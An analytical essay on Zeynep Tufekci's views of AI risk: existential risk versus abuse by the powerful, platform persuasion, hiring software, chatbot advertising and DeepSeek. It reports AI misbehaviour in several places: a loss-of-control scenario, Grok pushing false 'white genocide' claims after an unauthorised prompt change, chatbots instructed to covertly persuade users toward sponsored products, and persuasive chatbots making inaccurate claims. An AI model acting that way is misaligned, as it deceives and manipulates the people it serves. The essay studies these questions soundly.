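# Zeynep Tufekci on existential AI risk, present-day harms and power

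## What Tufekci has said about catastrophic AI risk

Zeynep Tufekci is a Turkish-American sociologist at Princeton University and an opinion writer for The New York Times. A former computer programmer, she studies how technology changes societies, and her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* is about protest movements that organise online. She was a Pulitzer Prize finalist in 2022 for commentary on the COVID-19 pandemic and is now writing a book about AI, according to the page *Zeynep Tufekci* from the Princeton AI and Society Lab, which she directs. Since 2017 she has argued that public debate about AI focuses on the wrong dangers, particularly machines turning against humanity.

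The danger Tufekci plays down is usually called existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that could never be overthrown would count, even if everyone survived it. The route to existential risk that researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop or correct them. Many researchers expect the danger to become serious with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, or with superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond that level.

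### The 2023 statement and the two camps

On May 30, 2023, AI researchers and company executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who had helped draft the statement, wrote in their essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 professors of AI had signed it. They said many signatories feared that within a decade or a few decades, people might build powerful systems they could not control.

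The reaction to that sentence shows the split between two loose groups. Researchers and advocates in the AI safety camp prioritize preventing catastrophe from very capable AI, while the AI ethics camp prioritizes the harms that deployed AI does now and who is accountable for them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in the spirit of the ethics camp. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

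Both camps acknowledge that AI does harm today. Brauner and Chan themselves cite the Dutch tax authority, which used AI-based risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, listed misuse and misinformation among the "immediate AI risks" in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well. The camps disagree about how seriously to take that threat, which problem should come first, and whether attention to one takes attention from the other.

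### Her remarks from 2017 to 2025

Well before the statement, Tufekci had said which AI risks she thought mattered most. In her September 2017 TED talk, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, she said that people who fear AI tend to picture humanoid robots run amok, like the Terminator. That "might be something to consider", she said, "but that's a distant threat." She argued that people should most fear "how the people in power will use artificial intelligence to control us", often without anyone noticing. Her examples came mostly from online advertising. The blurb on TED's page for the talk (2017) says the machines "aren't even the real threat", which goes further than she did, since she considered them a lesser concern but didn't dismiss them.

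Tufekci said in the talk that even the programmers cannot tell how these systems sort people into categories: "we're growing intelligence that we don't truly understand". Brauner and Chan start from nearly the same observation, that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as their makers intend. She concludes that companies and states will exploit people by means nobody can inspect, while Brauner and Chan conclude that stronger systems could escape human control altogether. The premise supports both conclusions, so anyone who accepts her account of opacity has some reason to worry about loss of control.

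Tufekci next addressed the subject in *Talking AI*, an interview with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. It was recorded at the Paris Peace Forum, which met on November 10 and 11, about half a year after the extinction statement, and GZERO Media (2023) published it on December 23. Tufekci complained that people talk too much about whether AI will become smarter than an average human, and Bremmer took her to mean existential risk. "Not even that," she answered, calling whether smarter AI brings existential risk "the other question". In her view, the important change comes when corporations and governments can do cheaply, and to everyone, what used to be too expensive or too laborious. After giving an example from hiring, she called this growing capacity in the hands of the powerful "an underrated risk and much more likely to happen" than Arnold Schwarzenegger coming down the corridor from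 the future.

That comparison favours her argument a little too easily, since nobody in the safety camp expects the events of The Terminator. In the scenario Brauner and Chan describe, competing organisations replace expensive human labour with AI, cut safety tests short and give the systems more autonomy. Production, management and military power end up in the hands of systems whose goals the organisations never managed to determine. This scenario starts with the process Tufekci describes, in which powerful institutions adopt AI because it is cheap. She may well think the later steps improbable, but in the interview she compares her own worry only with the film.

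By late 2025 Tufekci no longer based her argument on how likely a robot catastrophe was. On December 2 she gave a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, to nearly 10,000 people, according to the Princeton AI and Society Lab's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). In NeurIPS's abstract of the talk, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she argues that doom and optimism share the mistake of treating AGI as the pivotal moment. She uses "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" to mean AI that disrupts society by being cheap, fast and everywhere without surpassing people. Such AI, she argues, can cause chaos and destruction "long before, or if ever, AGI is reached".

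*Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* (Klenske, 2025) reports a talk she gave to radiologists in Chicago the same week. "AI's existential threat isn't that it's going to terminate humanity", she told them, but that it will make some things too easy. She uses "existential" in a different sense from the safety camp, so a reader could wrongly think that she and the signatories of 2023 are ranking the same thing. She also called her own nightmare "less Terminator and more Big Brother". This was a change from 2017, when she said that Orwell's *1984* was "not the correct dystopia for the 21st century" because the new kind of control would be quiet and people would not feel it. According to Yin, who attended the NeurIPS keynote and wrote it up under its title, she brought Big Brother back because she thinks people will themselves demand cameras and checks everywhere once they can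 no longer trust a video or a document.

Her lab's position is the most conciliatory and the hardest to define. In its undated *Executive Summary for AI and Society Lab at Princeton*, the lab grants that "many of the risks of powerful AI in those discussions deserve attention". It then argues that AI may wreak social havoc "way before, and regardless of" any mass replacement of workers or arrival of the Terminator. It later says the urgent challenge of the moment is chatbots that companies tune to hold people's attention and sell influence over them, "rather than far-fetched future scenarios". On its home page, *Are we having the wrong AI nightmares?*, the lab calls the ideas of AGI as saviour and the Terminator as killer "alluring intellectual pursuits".

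A risk can be far-fetched and still deserve attention, like a large asteroid impact. But the lab does not list which risks it puts in which category. It might count loss of control among the many risks that deserve attention or among the scenarios it dismisses, and its concession would matter much more in the first case.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Tufekci does not deny in any of these texts that AI could kill everyone. The closest she comes is the phrase "if ever", with which she questions whether anyone will build AGI, not whether AGI would be dangerous.

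In 2017, Tufekci said flatly that catastrophe was distant. Since then she has made the point only in relative terms, with the phrases "long before" and "way before". It is also the claim of hers that has held up least well. Brauner and Chan reported in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, expected AI to surpass people broadly within five to 20 years. In *For AI leaders Doom is a form of hype!*, the media scholar Saka (2026) quotes a BBC report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, sees a "greater than 10% chance" that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Saka is exasperated by the figure and regards such statements as hype. It is one person's estimate and doesn't prove that the danger is near. Still, the claim that catastrophe is distant now needs an argument, though in 2017 it could be made in passing.

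In the 2023 interview, Tufekci made a different claim, that catastrophe is less likely than abuse by the powerful. Almost anyone in the safety camp could agree, since governments and companies already misuse AI and a catastrophe may never happen. They could accept the claim without taking a view on which of the two deserves more work.

In 2025 Tufekci claimed, in the abstract and in the lab's summary, that other harms will come first whether or not AGI arrives. The claim has two parts. The first, that cheap, widespread AI can do great damage without AGI, requires no forecast about AGI and would hold even if AGI came next year. The second, that the damage will come *long* before AGI, does depend on a forecast. She told the radiologists that people, herself included, have a poor record at predicting what technology will do, which is a reason to rely more on the first part.

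Tufekci has ranked catastrophic AI risk below other AI dangers for eight years, but her reasons have changed. In 2017 she argued that it was more distant, in 2023 that it was less likely, and by 2025 mainly that AI does damage even without AGI, which is the best of the three arguments. The danger she ranks first has also shifted, from hidden manipulation towards a breakdown of trust that ends in open surveillance.

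### Does the ranking follow?

Even if she is right that abuse by the powerful is likelier than catastrophe and would come sooner, whether it should take priority also depends on how bad each outcome would be and how much good extra effort would do. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how these four factors interact. They compare spending the same extra sum on either problem, with all harm expressed as an equivalent number of deaths.

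| Invented case | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Chance after extra effort | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse by the powerful | 50% | 10 million | 5 million | 45% | 500,000 |
| Extinction | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million | 0.995% | 400,000 |

In this example, abuse is 50 times as likely as extinction, but extinction carries 16 times the expected harm because so many more people die. Spending the money against abuse still does slightly more good, since the money barely changes the chance of extinction. If the same money lowered that chance to 0.99% instead of 0.995%, it would avoid 800,000 deaths and do more good against extinction than against abuse. The likelihood and timing of the harms are the same in both versions, and nobody can measure a difference of five thousandths of a percentage point.

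Tufekci has a reply, though she does not present it as one. The calculation assumes that the harms she worries about are modest, but she thinks the transition itself could be enormously destructive. In the NeurIPS abstract, she credits the printing press with setting off religious wars that killed proportionally more people than all major wars and pandemics since. Yin's notes give the figure behind this claim, about a third of the German population. The claim is plausible for Germany but wrong for the world, since the Second World War alone killed about 3% of humanity and the Thirty Years' War, the deadliest of the religious wars, killed nearer 1%. But her argument does not depend on that comparison. If printing helped tear a continent apart by changing how people communicate, AI might do the same.

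In the invented figures, a 5% chance that the transition kills a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, gives an expected harm of 40 million deaths, half that of extinction. If extra effort lowers the chance to 4.5%, it avoids four million expected deaths, more than spending the money on extinction risk would avoid in either version. On numbers like these, her ranking holds because of severity and what the money can do, the two considerations she says least about.

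Humanity could not recover from extinction as Germany recovered from its wars, so a person who counts all the generations that might otherwise have lived will put the harm of extinction far above eight billion deaths. Tufekci's scenario would have to be permanent to match that harm, and it might be. She said in 2017 that a new authoritarianism could "envelop us like a spider's web". If nobody could ever escape it, it would be an existential risk by the ordinary definition, but she has not argued that it would last forever.

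The other objection is about timing, and it draws on something Tufekci said in her own interview. She had recently talked to Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, who told her that guardrails are hard to add later because companies create "facts on the ground" and governments then hesitate to touch a profitable business. Tufekci took this as a reason to regulate early. It is an equally good reason to start early on catastrophic risk, and Brauner and Chan say much the same when they warn that even 20 years is little time to build international controls. Her best answer is probably that the order in which problems are addressed still matters, because a society whose courts and newspapers can no longer establish what happened will be bad at governing anything more dangerous later.

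The two sides also disagree about a factual question, which is what extra effort can achieve. Tufekci told Bremmer that AI is not like nuclear weapons, where governments can guard the enriched uranium. The methods are old and fairly simple, she said, and others will have them. Governments can still forbid particular uses, such as facial recognition on phones, as they forbid heavy metals in food. Brauner and Chan think governments do have something to guard, because the most capable systems need large amounts of computing power, which governments could monitor. If they are right, work on catastrophic risk could meaningfully reduce that risk, whereas Tufekci's view implies that the effort would do more good directed at rules about use.

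## Surveillance and manipulation: advertising, hiring and the Grok chatbot

### Advertising and the persuasion architecture

Supermarkets put sweets beside the till at a child's eye level, so that children will whine for them while their parents pay. In her 2017 talk Tufekci called this a persuasion architecture, an environment designed to steer people's choices. A shop has room for only a few products by the till and must show every customer the same ones. She argued that an online company can build a separate display for each of billions of people, aim it at that person's weaknesses and show it on their private screen.

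Her example was selling plane tickets to Las Vegas. Advertisers used to guess at likely buyers, such as retired couples or men between 25 and 35. Facebook, she said, collects what people post, where they log in and even what they type and delete, and buys further records from data brokers. A machine-learning system finds what past buyers had in common and scores new people by how closely they match. The system might find that tickets sell best to people with bipolar disorder who are about to become manic, since many people overspend and gamble during mania. The company would then be exploiting an illness without knowing it, because such systems are opaque.

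She supported this hypothetical case with an anecdote. A computer scientist told her he had predicted mania from social media posts before any clinical symptoms appeared, but had felt unable to publish the result. If he was right, a system can infer the illness, but that doesn't show that an advert would then work on the person. She used voting as her evidence that platforms change what people do.

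*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of a Facebook reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million adults saw the reminder with an "I Voted" button and photographs of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw it without the photographs, and 613,000 saw nothing. The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw nothing, while the reminder without faces made no difference. The researchers estimated that the message brought out 340,000 voters, 60,000 directly and 280,000 through their close friends.

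Tufekci quoted that total correctly. She also said that a repeat in 2012, with 270,000 extra voters, showed the first result was no fluke, but the repeat is weaker evidence than she suggested. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) estimated the direct effect at 0.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44, after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment, the effect could not be distinguished from chance.

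She then asked what would happen if a platform turned out only one candidate's supporters, and pointed out that about 100,000 votes had decided the 2016 presidential election. The power she describes is real, but it decides only very close elections. The 2016 votes were in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which have about 9% of the US population. If 340,000 extra voters were spread evenly over the country, about 30,000 would live in those three states, too few to change the result even if they all backed the same candidate. But George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, as Bond and colleagues note, and a one-sided reminder of the same strength could easily have reversed that result.

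The reminder also differed sharply from the Las Vegas adverts. It was open and non-partisan, almost every user got the same one, and it worked mostly through friends who probably knew each other offline.

Tufekci ended by arguing that either Facebook is a half-trillion-dollar con whose adverts don't work, or its influence is of great concern. But adverts can be very profitable even if they sway almost no one. If an advert costs one cent to show and each sale brings $50 of profit, it pays for itself when one viewer in 5,000 buys. Facebook's value is therefore weak evidence of its power over any particular person.

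### Do feeds change political views?

Facebook and YouTube make money by keeping people on the service and selling access to their attention. While studying Donald Trump's supporters, Tufekci watched one of his rallies a few times on YouTube, and the site then began to play her white supremacist videos, each more extreme than the last. She thought the business model explained this, and guessed that the algorithm had learned that more extreme videos keep people watching.

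Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite and test this claim of hers in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants picked videos from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted three to one towards the view in the video they had just watched. In the fourth, they watched a series of videos that either stayed at one level or grew more extreme. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The sessions lasted half an hour at most, and the researchers say they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small, vulnerable group.

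Tufekci may still have been right about the YouTube of 2017. The company changed its recommendations in 2019, and *Systematic review* found that six of seven earlier studies implicated the recommender in leading people to extremist videos. Later evidence against the recommender is much weaker. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) tracked 1,181 people in 2020 and found that most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who were already resentful about race or gender and often subscribed. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used automated accounts to follow trails of recommendations. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average score of videos for the most right-wing accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

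The large studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election are also evidence against her view. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues spent three months showing 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of eight measures of attitude changed, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Meta, which owns Facebook, took part in the research but could not block publication. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the researchers replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

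A newer experiment suggests why. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions to the right. For instance, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have the same priorities as Republicans and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. Switching it off for people who already had it did not shift their opinions. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The 2020 studies took something away from people who had used the algorithm for years, so they could have missed such an effect.

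Party allegiance and hostility between the parties didn't change on X, but a more direct intervention did affect that hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for 10 days. According to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, the shift among about 1,200 participants matched what would previously have taken at least three years. Overall, the evidence supports a modest version of Tufekci's claim, that whoever controls a feed can nudge opinion, sometimes lastingly. It doesn't support her claim that YouTube pulls masses of ordinary viewers towards extremism.

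### Hiring and the price of a bad guess

Job applicants cannot ignore a rejection by software the way people can ignore an advertisement. In the GZERO Media interview, Tufekci described an employer who turns to hiring software because human recruiters favour people like themselves. The software copies the recruiters' prejudices about race and gender, and the employer measures the bias and corrects it. Tufekci welcomed all this and thought software might be easier to correct than people. But if the employer has asked for applicants who resemble its best staff, the system may also reject everyone prone to depression. An interviewer could not do that, because the tendency seldom shows in an interview, but AI can infer it from Instagram posts, she said, citing scientific studies. The employer can check its hiring by race, but it would never see this pattern because it keeps no record of who is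 prone to depression.

In this example, the employer sets a goal and the system meets it by excluding people, though nobody decided to exclude them and the employer can't see how it happens. The AI safety camp fears a larger version of this problem from stronger systems, so the example is hard to classify simply as something powerful people do to everyone else.

Her other example fits better because the employer wants the result. Finding out whether someone is likely to organise a union might once have cost $10,000 per person, she said, so no company would investigate its whole staff. With a tool that is right 80% of the time for 10 cents, a company could afford to investigate everyone.

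At her prices, an imaginary company with 10,000 staff would spend $100 million to investigate everybody, but only $1,000 to scan them. Suppose 100 of the staff are likely organisers, and the tool flags 80% of them and correctly clears 80% of everyone else. It would then flag 80 likely organisers and miss 20. It would also flag 1,980 of the 9,900 other staff, so only 80 of the 2,060 people flagged, about 4%, would be likely organisers.

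The tool is very poor at identifying organisers. Only 80 of the 2,060 people it flags are organisers, and a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of the staff. But the employer may not need to know which people are organisers. If it quietly passes over everyone on the list for promotion, it holds back four-fifths of the organisers, along with 1,980 other people who will never learn why. It could also investigate only the people on the list, for $20.6 million, and find the same 80 organisers.

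Cheap, inaccurate tools are therefore most dangerous when their mistakes don't hurt the user. An employer with 50 applicants for each job can reject good people at random and still fill its posts, but one that struggles to hire cannot. Tufekci named no company that screens people this way, so her example shows that low prices make the practice possible but not how common it is.

### Grok and white South Africans

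Tufekci's next example is a real event. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began putting false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into its answers to unrelated questions. It did this on X, which Musk also owns, and appeared normal again the next day, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. Tufekci wrote a New York Times column about the episode, which she took as a warning of how much power one company has over what millions of people read. A company can change a chatbot for every user at once, whereas a newspaper owner who wants to push a story needs editors and reporters to go along with it.

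When users asked Grok why it was giving odd answers about South Africa, its replies included what looked like a quotation from its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before any conversation starts. According to these replies, Grok was to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and bring it up even where it was irrelevant. Such replies are weak evidence by themselves. Tufekci calls language models plausibility engines because they produce what seems likely without establishing whether it is true. Grok could have made up the secret instruction because it was a plausible explanation for a day of odd answers.

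But a model can also repeat its real instructions, since they are part of the text it works from. Grok seems to have done so in February 2025, when its replies disclosed an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer had given it such an instruction. In May, xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review and modified the chatbot, but it did not name the employee or say what the change was. Its account supports the suspicion that somebody had tampered with Grok, but does not confirm the wording in Grok's replies or who was behind the change.

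xAI promised to publish the system prompt, watch Grok constantly and stop employees from changing its instructions without permission. These measures would probably catch another crude attempt. They restrain employees, however, and Tufekci's worry is about owners, whose changes would have permission. A published prompt also leaves out whatever the company does in training. Internal documents that Business Insider reviewed told xAI's data annotators, the people who label examples for training, to mark answers that expressed "woke ideology".

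Users noticed the change in May because it was absurd and Grok was replying in public. A slight slant that appeared only in private chats, in answers to questions about South Africa, would have been much harder to detect.

### Advertising reaches the chatbots

Money gives most companies a steadier motive than politics for slanting a chatbot. Tufekci's AI and Society Lab at Princeton predicts in its *Executive Summary* that at least some companies will adopt social media's engagement model, through adverts, shopping recommendations, affiliate links and sponsored answers. A few corporations would then own machines that advise, flatter and keep company with billions of people, and could offer that influence to "the highest bidder or strongest government". The lab calls this the big problem that the debate on AI alignment misses. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its makers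 intend. A chatbot that skilfully sells its users things they don't need would count as aligned by that definition, so the lab is asking whose intentions the system should serve.

The prediction about adverts has come true. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google put adverts into AI Overviews, its AI-written answers to searches, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that companies had earlier described advertising in chats as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Still, showing an advert near an answer is a much smaller step than having the chatbot argue for the advertiser.

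Salvi and colleagues measured how much that difference matters by letting 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one to keep from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading chatbots.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
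|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

By chance alone, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Replacing a search page with a chatbot that described the books neutrally made no significant difference. The share rose sharply when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and the drop with labels was small enough to be chance. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, but it still worked on many people, and very few could tell which books the chatbot had promoted.

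The stakes were low, since about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, but the experiment is the best support for Tufekci's old claim that companies can steer people without their noticing. The danger it shows also depends on a decision by the company, as she would expect. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This gives users some defence, but they have to suspect the chatbot before they would think to use it.

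### How persuasive are chatbots about politics?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the average set-up moved people 9.4 points and the most persuasive 15.9. In a follow-up on one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

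These results don't fit the mechanism Tufekci described in 2017, in which AI persuades people by finding each person's weak spot. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.43 points. The researchers supplied only opinions and demographic details, so richer data, such as years of private messages, might do more. Persuasive AI also isn't limited to the powerful. With extra training, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

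Chatbots can also shift support for candidates. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* describes experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots had larger effects than video adverts usually do. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not carry over to a real campaign.

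People are persuasive too, so a fairer test compares chatbots with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage over coached debaters vanished when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, so that advantage came from speed and length. This is close to Tufekci's point that AI matters because it does things cheaply and at scale.

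In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the effect on signing came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. A campaign could use such a tool to mobilise its own side, much as the Facebook reminder brought out people who might have stayed at home.

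Warnings seem to help people resist political persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people, some of whom first read a short notice that chatbots can sound confident while giving biased or selective information. The notice made them less susceptible to persuasion. With sponsored books, however, a warning and labels together made no significant difference.

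In most of these experiments, the researchers paid people to sit through the conversation. Few voters will spend nine minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot outside a survey, and the researchers regard this as the main limit on AI persuasion. It severely limits political parties and foreign governments, which have to find an audience first. It hardly applies to the companies that own the popular chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to those chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one of these companies chose to push a candidate the way the researchers' chatbots pushed books, it would already have an audience.

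## "Good-enough" AI: DeepSeek, cover letters and forged evidence

### The DeepSeek column

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as the best American ones, and said it had spent a fraction as much to build it. American commentators argued over whether DeepSeek had stolen work from OpenAI or hoarded forbidden chips. In *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, a New York Times column from February 2025, Tufekci wrote that these were not the most important questions, and that the real lesson was that America's approach to AI safety and regulation "was largely nonsense".

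She meant the belief that the United States could keep powerful AI to itself. President Biden had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and President Trump had just backed Stargate, a plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing to keep America ahead. Tufekci thought neither could work, since the methods are old and widely known. A finished model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it and build on it, and some models fit on a USB stick. She also suspected the motives of companies that warned of existential danger, since restrictions in the name of safety held back their competitors.

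Tufekci called the idea that everything before AGI is a warm-up "a convenient falsehood", because good-enough AI had already arrived. She wanted people to ask who will be left behind, which rights are under threat, which institutions will need rebuilding, and how the public can benefit. She argued that if the spread of AI endangers computer networks, governments should strengthen the networks instead of only restricting exports. Stronger networks would also help against the "future rogue AI" that she accused others of fantasising about.

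A week earlier, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had drawn the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). The chip controls took full effect only in October 2023, and DeepSeek had used chips that China could still import before then. The foundation expected the American lead to grow as those chips aged and American companies bought better ones. It quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that money was never the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". It also disputed the idea that cheaper training makes chips less important, arguing that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable.

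The foundation agreed with Tufekci about older models, though. It expected models as capable as those of 2024 to spread whatever governments did, and thought attempts to license their release would probably fail. They disagree about the newest models. Tufekci thinks America cannot re-establish its dominance, while the foundation thinks more computing power can preserve it.

In late 2026 the best models anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. A lead of a few months can't keep other countries from getting a dangerous ability for long, which supports Tufekci's argument. But it might give defenders time to fix the weaknesses a new model can exploit, which is the kind of preparation she wants. The size of the gap doesn't show how much of it the chip controls caused.

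Her column is weakest where she moves from containment to safety rules in general. Besides the chip restrictions, she criticised a Biden order setting safety and security requirements for AI. Even if China can build the same models, it may be worth making American companies test theirs, just as a country can set safety standards for its own cars when others do not.

### What she would regulate

Tufekci wants governments to regulate AI. In the GZERO Media interview, she said she would treat facial recognition like heavy metals in food, because anyone with the software on their phone could point it at a stranger, learn their name and look up everything else about them. That would help stalkers and end anonymity in public. She was also pleased that so many governments were trying out rules. She said nobody can foresee how AI will develop, so governments should see how each rule works and try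 again.

A student reporter at MIT seems to have understood Tufekci differently. The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025) covers a lecture she gave there on February 24, a few weeks after the column. It says that governments are under growing pressure to regulate, restrict and control generative AI, and that Tufekci considers this the wrong approach. But that is the reporter's paraphrase. In the quoted remark, Tufekci says only that it is "the most naïve thought in all of history" to expect AI to be "your tool and your tool alone". She was objecting to the hope of keeping AI from others, as she had in the column, and someone can reject that hope and still want to ban particular uses.

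Her later remarks support this reading. In a lecture in London on June 4, 2026, she urged governments to mandate guardrails, according to the organiser, the Fulbright Commission. She said companies were causing "digital pollution" without having to clean it up. She also criticised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for turning a public problem into a matter of individual consent. This fits her comparison with food, since governments don't ask each shopper to consent to lead in food.

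Her position is consistent, but a ban on uses works better against some people than others. Food inspectors have a limited number of manufacturers to check. Regulators could likewise stop phone makers and app stores from offering facial recognition. They would find it much harder to stop someone who has downloaded a model and forges videos at home, for the reasons Tufekci gives about USB sticks.

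She may also be too quick to dismiss imperfect controls. The Tech reports that she said nuclear weapons spread even though the United States guarded the secret. In her column she had said that inspections and controls on uranium "had a clear effect", which is closer to the truth. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. AI is much easier to copy, but the nuclear case shows that controls can be worth having even if they are imperfect.

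### Why making things easy can cause trouble

Tufekci developed the idea of good-enough AI in a lecture she has given in several versions, at MIT, at NeurIPS, to radiologists in Chicago and at King's College London. She begins with earlier inventions that people misjudged, such as the car. People called the first cars horseless carriages and asked whether they were faster than horses, but did not foresee traffic jams, suburbs or climate change. According to Klenske, she told the radiologists that "replacing a horse with a car is one thing", but replacing 100,000 horses changes how a whole system functions. She thinks people make the same mistake when they ask whether AI is smarter than a person, instead of whether it is good enough to use on a huge scale.

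Scale matters so much in her argument because many tasks have a second purpose. Writing a school essay teaches a pupil to think, and the finished essay also shows the teacher that the pupil has done some thinking. It shows this only because essays are hard to write. At MIT she compared society to Jenga, where removing one block can bring down others that seemed unrelated.

According to Yin, Tufekci said in the NeurIPS keynote that AI is destroying five kinds of proof: proof of effort, authenticity, accuracy, sincerity and humanity. A polished paper full of references used to suggest that its author knew the subject, but a language model can now give nonsense the same polish. Chatbots use "I" and give answers meant to please, so they appear sincere without being so. People value art partly because another vulnerable human made it, and they can no longer be sure that a human did.

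Institutions still need proof after the old kind fails, and Tufekci expects them to turn to prestige, personal connections or surveillance. She told the radiologists that some teachers already make students write their essays on camera.

In London she also called AI "a useful toaster", good at frequent and predictable tasks but unreliable at others. According to King's College London, she thinks fears of mass unemployment are largely misplaced, partly because AI has struggled even with customer service. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her lecture, because AI that can forge a video or write a letter that impresses an employer is more capable than the toaster comparison suggests. But her argument about proof doesn't require AI to be limited, and better AI would make the problem worse.

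### Cover letters

Job applications are the easiest place to test the argument. Economists have studied this kind of proof since Michael Spence's work on signalling in 1973. In Spence's theory, a signal must be difficult to send, and more difficult for the people employers want to avoid. Suppose a carefully tailored letter improves an applicant's prospects by an amount worth $5. A good programmer quickly understands what the job involves and can write the letter with $3 worth of effort, while a poor one would need $8 worth. Only the good programmer will bother, so the employer can use the letter to distinguish between them. If AI writes it for nothing, both will send one and the employer can no longer tell them apart this way.

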